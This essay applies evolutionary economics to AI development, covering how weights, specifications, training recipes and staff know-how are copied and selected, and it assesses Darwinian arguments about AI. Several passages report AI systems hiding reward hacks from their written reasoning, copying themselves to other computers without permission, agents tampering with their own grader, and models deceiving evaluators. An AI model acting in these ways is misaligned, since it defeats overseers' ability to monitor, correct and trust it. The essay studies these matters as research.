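AI developers keep much of what they know in computer files, whereas a bottle factory keeps most of its working knowledge in the practice of its crews. Files are easy to copy and remain when employees leave, so a theory built on routines may fit some parts of AI companies much better than others.

Four things in such a company could function as routines. A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training sets the weights, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can then run the model. A specification is a document describing how a developer wants its models to behave. Anthropic's constitution describes the values and character the company wants its model Claude to have, and OpenAI's Model Spec includes rules about whose instructions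 take priority when they conflict. A training recipe is the data, objectives, settings and order of steps a developer uses to produce a model. The fourth is the staff's know-how, such as an engineer's sense that a training run is going wrong before any alarm has gone off.

| Candidate | Repeated action by several people? | How long it lasts | Copying | What changes it | Effect on the firm's success |
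|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | No, a file | As long as someone keeps the file | Exact | Further training | Large, since the product runs on them |
| Specification | No, a document | Until the next revision | Exact as text, loose as behavior | Editing | Unclear |
| Training recipe | Only while staff carry it out | Across several models, with changes | Exact on paper, but results vary | Experiments and adaptation to new tasks | Better or cheaper models |
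| Know-how | Yes, if the staff work as a group | While enough of the group stays | Slow, through people | Experience and departures | Hard to separate from the recipe's |

### Weights and their descendants

Weights are not a pattern of action, because a stored file does nothing. A running model, like the program that set every price at cost plus 20 percent, can act repeatedly and reliably, but no group of people performs the action. If an insurance office uses a model to draft letters that employees check and send, the office has a routine, and the weights are part of its equipment.

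Weights are excellent replicators. In Hodgson and Knudsen's terms, the original file helps cause the copy, supplies all the information in it, and still exists afterward. Nelson and Winter's models assumed that a growing firm reproduces its technique faultlessly, which is doubtful for factories but true of weights. Heritability (h²) in the breeder's formula would be 1. Unlike routines, weights don't decay when unused.

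Identical weights can still produce different behavior in different settings. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the language model Qwen, or trained it further, on a small set of examples that each began with an instruction telling the model it was Qwen. In one set of tests, the model's answers about its favorite animal mentioned wolves about 50 percent of the time with that instruction and 13 percent without it. A customer who installs an exact copy of a model and writes new instructions for it may not get the behavior the developer tested.

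Developers also change the copies. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg's *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and build on each other's. Across 320,065 links between a parent model and one derived from it, the license changed in 15 percent and the listed task, such as translation or text classification, changed in 23 percent.

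Two models fine-tuned from the same parent were also more similar to each other than either was to the parent. Random copying errors would make siblings less alike than parent and child. If each child independently changed 10 percent of its parent's traits, two siblings would differ from each other in up to 19 percent. Laufer and colleagues concluded that developers tend to change models in the same directions, for example from many languages to English only. This pattern is closer to a firm's search than to random mutation.

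However, the study compared the models' labels and documentation, not their weights or behavior. The descendants' documentation was on average about half as long as the parents', and about 30 percent of derived models had documentation marked as generated by software. Two siblings may therefore look alike partly because their developers used the same tool to upload them. The study is good evidence of how people redirect and relabel models, but it cannot be used to estimate how heritable the models' behavior is.

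### Copying a model from its output

Distillation means training a "student" model on the output of a "teacher" model. It lets AI developers do something close to reproducing a rival's furnace crew by buying its bottles, which a bottle maker cannot do. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) calls distillation one of the most widely used techniques in language model development.

The Chinese company DeepSeek used distillation after building R1, a reasoning model, with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and receives a reward for good results. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reported that small models trained on R1's output did better than small models trained with the same reinforcement learning. But distillation gives an imitator a capability without the routine behind it. The imitator may have a model that solves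 many of the same problems and still not know how to build the original.

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a student model can also inherit traits not mentioned in its training data, an effect they called subliminal learning. In a typical experiment, researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They remove everything except the numbers and fine-tune a student on them. The student then names cats more often as its favorite animal. If this happens in ordinary development, companies may be passing on traits that nobody chose, much as the artillery crews passed on their three-second pause.

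Researchers disagree about how robust this inheritance is. Nief and colleagues called it an artifact of LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small addition to the weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, and it also generally disappeared when the opening instruction changed. But Tang, Anand and Paulo (*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, 2026) found it after training all the weights of Pythia, a much smaller model, so LoRA is not always necessary.

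Tang and colleagues also measured how much the transfer of a preference depends on teacher and student starting from the same model. When both started from the same Pythia model, 97 percent of students favored the teacher's animal more strongly than any student in a control group trained on numbers from a model without the preference. Among those 97 percent, the median gain over the controls was 35.3 percentage points. Between Pythia and OLMo, which have different architectures, only 14 percent of students exceeded every control, with a median gain of 2.5 points. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer from an OLMo teacher to a Qwen student, which chose cats 2.0 percent of the time before training and 1.2 percent after.

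This kind of inheritance therefore looks strong mainly between closely related models. It could still matter to a company that uses one model to write training data for its successor. But a small model's preference for certain animals is very different from a trait that wins or loses customers.

### Specifications as nominal routines

A specification resembles a nominal routine, the procedure as prescribed, because a model's behavior can depart from the text. Unlike a staff manual, which employees can ignore, a specification can influence behavior even if the finished model never reads it, because developers can use it to write training examples and grade the model's answers.

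How closely a model's behavior follows its written specification depends on the training. A rival that copied Anthropic's constitution word for word would still need a training recipe that gets a model to follow it, so two companies with identical documents could produce models that behave quite differently.

Both Anthropic and OpenAI have revised their specifications. Comparing the versions would show how the companies' intentions changed, but finding out whether behavior changed too would require putting the same test questions to each model. Rivals can read both specifications for free, so the text alone can hardly explain a lasting advantage, but the practice of writing a specification, training on it, testing the result and revising it might. That practice is a routine if several people carry it out in a regular way for each new model.

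### What a recipe leaves out

Developers often publish a model's weights without its recipe. *Puro-2B* (2026) distinguishes these open-weight releases from open-recipe ones, which also include the training code, detailed settings, and either the data or a way to reconstruct it. Outsiders who have only the weights can run and fine-tune a model but cannot repeat its training.

Even a complete recipe does not reproduce a model exactly, because training involves chance. A random number called the seed determines, among other things, the order in which the model sees its examples. Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, ran each of 36 fine-tuning recipes 59 times. The runs of one recipe, which trains a model to detect made-up answers, differed only in the seed. Most scored about 0.97 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5, but about one in five fell below the required level, and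 several scored little better than guessing.

These training failures are a source of copying error separate from tacit knowledge, since the same team ran the same code each time. Adapting a recipe was also risky. One recipe that never failed on its original task failed in most runs on a related task. Imitators get little warning of this. Choi and colleagues surveyed 300 fine-tuned models on Hugging Face and found none whose documentation reported how often training failed. The training jobs that produced these failure rates were fairly small, however, so the rates are weak evidence about the largest jobs.

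DeepSeek's R1 provided a test of imitation, because the company published its weights and described its method but did not release its training data. *How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities* (2025) describes attempts by several teams to reproduce the results by April 2025. *DAPO* (2025) started from a base model that DeepSeek had also used. Trained with a plain version of DeepSeek's method, the model scored 30 percent on problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition, compared with 47 percent for DeepSeek's own model. With five added techniques, it reached 50 percent in half as many training steps. *SRPO* (2025) also reports 50 percent, with a different set of changes.

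The initial 17-point gap suggests that the published description lacked something important. But the missing knowledge was not necessarily tacit, since the DAPO team could describe all five of its techniques in a paper. DeepSeek may have known similar techniques and not published them, or it may have used different ones, in which case the teams reached the same capability by different routines.

Some apparent improvements also disappear when others check them. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) retested several models that teams had made by further training the same small DeepSeek model. One team had reported gains of 10 to 15 percent, but the retest found no statistically significant improvement. Only one model, DeepScaleR, clearly improved across the tests. A developer can therefore adopt a recipe that does not work, just as firms in Nelson and Winter's growth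 simulation sometimes misjudged a new technique.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Papers Don't Tell You*, looked more directly at what machine-learning papers leave out. They built an AI agent to look for three kinds of tacit knowledge that the sociologist Harry Collins distinguished. The agent searches the code of related papers for details that authors omit because they expect readers to know them from those papers. It runs its own code and studies the errors to look for what practitioners know by feel but cannot easily explain. It compares many similar projects to find conventions that a research community shares but no individual could fully spell out. On 40 papers, the performance of the agent's code still differed from that of the original code by 10 percent on average.

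If agents get better at replicating research, tacitness will protect firms less than it did in Nelson and Winter's account, but so far agents have found the task hard. In *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, Zhao, Magka and Jiang (2025) asked agents to reproduce 19 known improvements to the training of a small model, and the agents struggled even with detailed hints. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (August 2026) still described frontier agents as proficient engineers that struggle with many of the scientific parts of replication.

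### A side effect of training at Google

A recipe can also affect a model in ways that are easy to miss. Google analyzed a training run to estimate the effects of applying training directly to a model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working toward an answer. The analysis looked at reward hacks, shortcuts that earn a high score in training without doing the task properly.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quoted measurements from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with hacking became 61 percent less frequent, but solution features associated with hacking became 26 percent more frequent. The share of hacks the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run that no longer exposed the reasoning, which suggests that the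 pressure on the reasoning caused the decline.

This was a small run and not part of any production model. But anyone who judged the model only by its written reasoning would have thought it was hacking less, when its solutions suggested it was hacking more. A company that copied such a recipe might copy the side effect without noticing it.

### Know-how and the people who have it

A training recipe, together with the unwritten know-how for using it, comes closest to Nelson and Winter's routine. People prepare the data, start a run, watch its progress and decide whether to stop it, each responding to what the others report. They do much the same for the next model. A rival with only the written recipe is like a franchise outlet that has the manual but no experienced staff.

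Google found that AI was taking over some parts of its AI research and development but that people were still involved. If AI agents eventually did all of this work, it would no longer fit Hodgson's definition of a routine, which requires a group of people. The know-how would then exist in files and might be as easy to copy as model weights.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) examined whether some companies are consistently better at making models. It compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, relating each model's score on a broad test to the computing power used to train it, its release date and its developer. The developer's identity explained 14 to 18 percent of the differences in scores. That share is evidence of a company-level advantage, but like total factor productivity, it partly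 measures what the researchers could not observe. It may reflect know-how, better data, or the quality of the teacher models from which a company distilled its own.

Models from the same company also differed more than expected if each company had a single stable routine. Among the ten main developers, after allowing for company and release date, models at the 90th percentile used computing power 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. Some of this gap probably arises because some models were built for purposes the test did not cover. Even so, the gap fits poorly with Nelson and Winter's simulated firms, which apply one technique to all their capital.

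Computing power accounted for 80 to 90 percent of the best models' performance. An AI company that buys more of it can get a better model from the same recipe, whereas a bottle maker that builds a second plant only gets more bottles. If investors provide the money, the AI company can overtake its rivals without a better recipe or a profit.

Researchers often move between these companies. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and in 2025 Meta hired researchers from OpenAI and other rivals for a new laboratory. As with the carmakers founded by former Olds employees, it is hard to tell whether a company that hires successful researchers is getting talent, know-how or both.

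Knowing how many people left together would help, since one person can bring the ideas behind a recipe but not the group that carried it out. An odd setting that appears at the old company and later at the new one, but nowhere else, would also be informative. If the old company's training runs went worse after the departures, the know-how had probably moved to the new company rather than being copied there, as seems to have happened in the law firms Phillips studied.

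### The unit of selection

Customers choose a product, which combines a model with instructions, tools, a price and often an app they already use. They do not choose training recipes, and most do not choose weights. A company can replace the model inside its product without losing a customer, and a mediocre model can gain millions of users because it comes with popular office software.

How much selection a researcher finds depends on the unit counted, as with the factories that copied technique B. Suppose two AI companies each serve half the market, and each replaces a model that solves 60 percent of its users' problems with one that solves 70 percent, made by the same recipe with more computing power. An economist who counts companies or recipes will attribute the whole 10-point gain to the within component. One who counts models will attribute it all to the between component, because all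 the users have moved to the new models and no model has changed.

Hodgson and Knudsen's test for an interactor gives different results for private and published weights. They treat a firm as the interactor for its routines partly because the routines are lost when the firm closes. Weights that exist only on a company's own computers may well be lost in the same way, but other people can go on using and fine-tuning published weights. A published recipe can also remain available after its company closes. Know-how is harder to classify, because the employees are still there after the company closes but may no longer work as a group.

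A researcher can reasonably study companies to explain who attracts investment, and products to explain what customers buy. To explain how a training method spreads, the researcher would have to follow the recipe across companies, including those that learned it from a paper or a new employee.

Selection also takes place within a single training run, where reinforcement learning makes some behaviors more common by rewarding them. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026) introduced a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The rewards come from the developer's grading procedure, usually before any customer has used the model, so a trait can spread during training whether or not it later helps the company make a profit.

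## What the record implies for Darwinian arguments about AI

Training rewards are one way for a trait to spread without anyone intending it. Several writers make a broader claim, that competition will decide what AI systems are like, whatever their developers want. An early and detailed version is by Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. Written as premises, the argument is:

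1. AI systems differ in their traits.
2. New systems resemble the earlier ones that developers copied, adapted or learned from.
3. Competition spreads systems with some traits faster than others.
4. Those traits therefore prevail, whatever developers intend.

The first three steps follow the biologist Richard Lewontin's 1970 conditions for natural selection. Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, adds that the winning traits will tend to be selfish, meaning they help a system spread at the expense of others, with or without intent. For example, one company may tell its AI agent never to break the law, while a rival tells its agent not to get caught. The rival's agent has more options, so Hendrycks expects it to do better and other companies to copy it.

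Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, rely much less on selection. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people largely because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation, and that this need will shrink as AI takes over the work. They use selection to make two further points. Firms that insist on close human oversight lose out to firms that don't, and ideas that badly harm the people who hold them have usually died out along with their communities. This limit on harmful ideas would weaken if AI systems could spread ideas by themselves. The main argument would stand even if AI systems inherited nothing from each other. One weak point, which *Why do we need social singularity* (2026) identifies in its critique of such scenarios, is the assumption that AI progress will continue uninterrupted while people gradually lose power.

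The debate in 2026 has mostly been about who selects AI systems. In April, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's *Evolvable AI* distinguished "breeder" scenarios, in which people decide which systems reproduce, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which nobody does. *The Selfish Machine*, by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich, had already compared AI development to the domestication of animals. An article at Human Progress makes the same point by noting that GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 after competing with other models in the wild.

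Both sides agree that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous but disagree about how close it is. Boudry thinks it is further off than the biologists claimed. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered that AI systems have already copied themselves to other computers without permission by exploiting security flaws.

### Why meeting the conditions is not enough

Hendrycks wrote that evolution by natural selection is assured under basic conditions, and that only its "intensity" is in question. The study of firms suggests that intensity is most of the question. Firms meet the conditions too, but in the four countries that Dosi and colleagues compared, shifts between manufacturers contributed little to productivity growth.

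Friedman's claim that competition makes firms act as if they maximized profit had a similar gap. Winter found that it held only under conditions Friedman had not stated. Hendrycks does state conditions and supports them with the Price equation, but that equation is an accounting identity, so it cannot show that a trait will spread.

An appendix to Hendrycks's paper gives a stricter version of the conditions, taken from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. The trait must be part of the reason why some individuals leave more copies, and differences in the trait must carry over "without developmental bias," meaning that the process of making successors must not itself push the trait in one direction. Developers who train a trait out of every new model create such a bias. The trait may still spread, depending on how strong selection for it is relative to that bias.

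*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models what happens when the bias is strong. In the model, AI programs design their own successors, and people decide how much computing power each program gets. A program's fitness is its share of that power. Harris showed that average fitness need not rise. If each program designs only one successor, and that successor is always a little worse, fitness falls forever because people never have anything better to choose.

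Harris also proved that fitness climbs to the highest reachable level if it has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance of starting a line of exact copies of itself. Developers can copy weights exactly, so real AI systems could meet the second condition if somebody keeps running the old models. Developers who retire a model when they release its successor make it less likely that the condition holds.

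### How much a successor inherits

Hendrycks's second premise requires only some similarity between one generation and the next, but the breeder's formula shows why a prediction also requires knowing how strong that similarity is. Suppose the models that win the most customers flatter users 10 percentage points more often than the average model. If heritability is 0.9, the next generation will flatter users 9 points more often than the old average. If it is 0.05, the difference will be half a point. Both figures satisfy the premise, but a developer could easily cancel out the half-point difference without noticing.

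A model with copied weights keeps a trait almost completely if its instructions stay the same. A model trained from scratch may inherit much less, and the amount probably differs from trait to trait. Kulveit and colleagues describe a trait that seems to have passed between companies. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes took on a moody, occasionally hostile personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, and these became training data for later models. Llama 3.1, from a different company, slipped into similar behavior after a few lines of prompting.

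This shows that a later model could play Sydney when prompted, but not that it would do so unprompted. Developers also now usually modify their products to prevent the behavior. To measure heritability, a researcher would have to give the same test to many parent models and their successors.

### What competition rewards

Markets select on profit, so a trait that customers don't pay for can spread only if it accompanies something they do pay for. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026), which cites Nelson and Winter's book, reports an experiment that produced an example. Each market had 20 AI agents that answered arithmetic problems, such as multiplying five-digit numbers. All ran on the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their written instructions. An agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. When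 one went bankrupt, a new agent replaced it, using a randomly reworded copy of the instructions from one of the five most profitable agents.

In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the other, wrong answers were free, but agents paid 1 unit for each token, or piece of text, they wrote. A third group had no money, and the researchers replaced two agents at random each round. The table gives averages over ten runs of 25 rounds.

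| Market | Accuracy at start | Accuracy at end | Tokens at start | Tokens at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| No selection | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

Nobody in the second market wanted wrong answers. Agents that worked through the problem step by step were more accurate, but they went bankrupt because they wrote more, and instructions such as "You are a silent calculator" spread. The agents could not have planned this, because they had no memory and did not know how the market paid them. The third group matters because rewording the instructions could have changed accuracy even without selection. Rewording may have raised accuracy somewhat, though with only ten runs the rise could be chance. If so, selection brought accuracy down to 10 percent despite whatever rise rewording caused.

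The experiment is good evidence that selection can change a trait that nobody priced. But Pilgrim and colleagues deliberately built in variation, inheritance and bankruptcy. They also left out anyone who might notice the wrong answers and fix the instructions. Customers who check answers would also stop paying for bad ones, so the result applies best to work that people can't or don't check.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) disagrees with Hendrycks and argues that people select AI for being useful, which makes it submissive and flattering, the opposite of selfish. But Hendrycks also predicted that AI systems would tell users what they want to hear, so observing flattery can't settle whether selection favors selfishness. Hendrycks even counts an AI that takes over a task and leaves people jobless as selfish. If almost anything that helps a product spread counts as selfish, no evidence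 could refute the claim that selection favors selfishness. Felin and Foss made the same complaint about routines.

### How the result depends on conditions

Selection favored innovative research in one of Winter's artificial industries and worked against it in the other. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, similarly found that selection could favor either aligned or self-directed AI systems. In their model, an aligned copy of an AI system uses some of its resources to help people, while a self-directed copy uses everything to reproduce. Copies in the same line share weights and computers, so one failure can affect all of them, and they may then need people to restore them.

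Suppose a self-directed copy leaves 2 copies in a normal year and an aligned one leaves 1.5. One year in ten, a failure shuts down the whole line, and people restore every aligned copy and none of the others. If a fraction f of the copies is aligned, the line's long-run growth rate is

0.9 × ln(2 − 0.5f) + 0.1 × ln(f)

This is highest when f is 0.4. A line with no aligned copies grows faster in normal years but disappears in the first failure. If people are bad at telling the copies apart and also restore more than about 31 percent of the self-directed ones, the fastest-growing line has no aligned copies.

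Lo and Zhao found that alignment can also disappear if AI systems learn to restore themselves, or if people stop making the effort to tell the copies apart. General benefits to humanity do not help an aligned line compete, because its rivals receive them too. Penalties that are too weak don't deter bad behavior, and penalties that are too strong favor systems that merely appear to comply or that evade control. The model shows that the four premises alone cannot predict the outcome, but it does not show which of these conditions will hold.

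### Few developers and many agents

In a large population of firms, many accidents average out. Only a handful of companies make the leading AI models, so a single price cut or distribution deal can change market shares regardless of the models' traits. A one-year change in shares is therefore weak evidence of selection for any particular trait.

AI developers can also redesign their products quickly. A bottle maker has to retrain its crews plant by plant, whereas an AI company can replace a model for all its customers at once. The difference is one of degree, since firms in Nelson and Winter's theory also search with a purpose. But it means that a redesign can reverse the effects of a year of selection among companies within a day.

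The population is much larger if one counts agents or adapted models, such as those on Hugging Face, instead of companies. Anyone who deploys an agent can write new instructions for it. People copy what seems to work, and no one oversees the whole process. Darwinian arguments are more plausible for this population than for the leading models, and Pilgrim and colleagues' experiment is about this kind of copying. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) argue that regulators need measurable thresholds for when a deployment has become evolvable enough to need controls on copying.

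### Careful developers and unplanned results

Hendrycks has a good reply to the comparison with domestication: AI developers, who are the breeders here, compete too. A developer who wants to stay in business can't choose traits freely, so what looks like artificial selection may largely follow the market. The earlier example of two firms that expanded until neither made a profit supports this, since neither had been careless.

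Competition can also have this effect without destroying any companies. Hendrycks's example of evolution outside biology is the web browser. Chrome displaced Internet Explorer, but Microsoft survived and built its next browser on the technology behind Chrome. According to Nelson, most better practices spread among firms this way. Kulveit and colleagues predict that firms with strict human oversight will lose out. They may therefore be wrong about how many firms fail, but right that strict oversight will become less common, if managers drop it to keep up with their rivals.

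Careful testing helps only with what the tests can detect. Müller and colleagues point out that developers have to judge complex systems by their behavior and can easily miss rare failures. Suppose a design change makes a model cheaper to run but causes a serious failure once in 100,000 uses. A developer who tests it 10,000 times has about a 90 percent chance of seeing no failure. If several developers run the same test, most will see no failure and adopt the change, so the flaw will spread.

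In Harris's model, if deceiving human evaluators adds to the fitness a program gains from its real ability, selection favors both ability and deception. Harris suggests allocating computing power by performance on well-defined tasks instead of human judgment. This would remove one opportunity for deception, but programs can also target a grading system. Lo and Zhao cite a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI in which roughly 1,200 agents directed much of their activity toward understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them.

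### Selection and redesign in one calculation

The method economists use to divide productivity growth into within and between components also works for an AI trait. Suppose three model lines make up the whole market, and the trait is agreeing with users who are wrong. The table gives each line's share of use and how often it shows the trait, at the start and a year later. The last three columns give the within, between and joint components in percentage points, using the starting shares and rates as the baseline.

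| Line | Share of use | Rate of trait | Within | Between | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% → 40% | 10% → 8% | −1.0 | −1.0 | +0.20 |
| B | 30% → 35% | 20% → 15% | −1.5 | +1.0 | −0.25 |
| C | 20% → 25% | 30% → 25% | −1.0 | +1.5 | −0.25 |
| All | 100% | 17% → 14.7% | −3.5 | +1.5 | −0.3 |

Selection favored the trait, since the two lines that showed it most gained users. If the developers had not changed their models, the average would have risen from 17 to 18.5 percent. But every developer reduced the trait, and this redesign outweighed selection, so the average fell. Someone who looked only at market shares would have predicted a rise.

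The developers would have to keep this up, because users would continue to move toward lines B and C if their preferences stayed the same. At the new rates, selection cannot raise the average above 25 percent, the rate of line C, unless somebody introduces a line with more of the trait.

Line C may have grown because it was cheap, so the between component does not show that users like being agreed with. The within component is also ambiguous, because a developer may change a model on principle or because customers are leaving. If all three developers had made their models more agreeable to keep their customers, the increase would have counted toward the within component, even though competition caused it.

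A real calculation would need each line's share of use, including use by businesses and use of copies that people run on their own computers. It would also need the same test of the trait at both dates, run on the versions people were using, with the instructions that came with them. Each test would need many trials, because with 1,000 at each date a fall from 10 to 8 percent could easily be chance. With 10,000, the test would usually detect it. Lines that appeared or disappeared during the year would need separate terms, as firms that enter or exit do.

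A developer could test whether the trait itself wins users by giving randomly chosen customers a version that differs only in how often it agrees with them, and seeing who stays. Developers would also have to record why they made each change. Without those records, researchers could measure how much redesign reduced the trait, but they couldn't tell whether developers would have made the same changes if customers had preferred the old versions.
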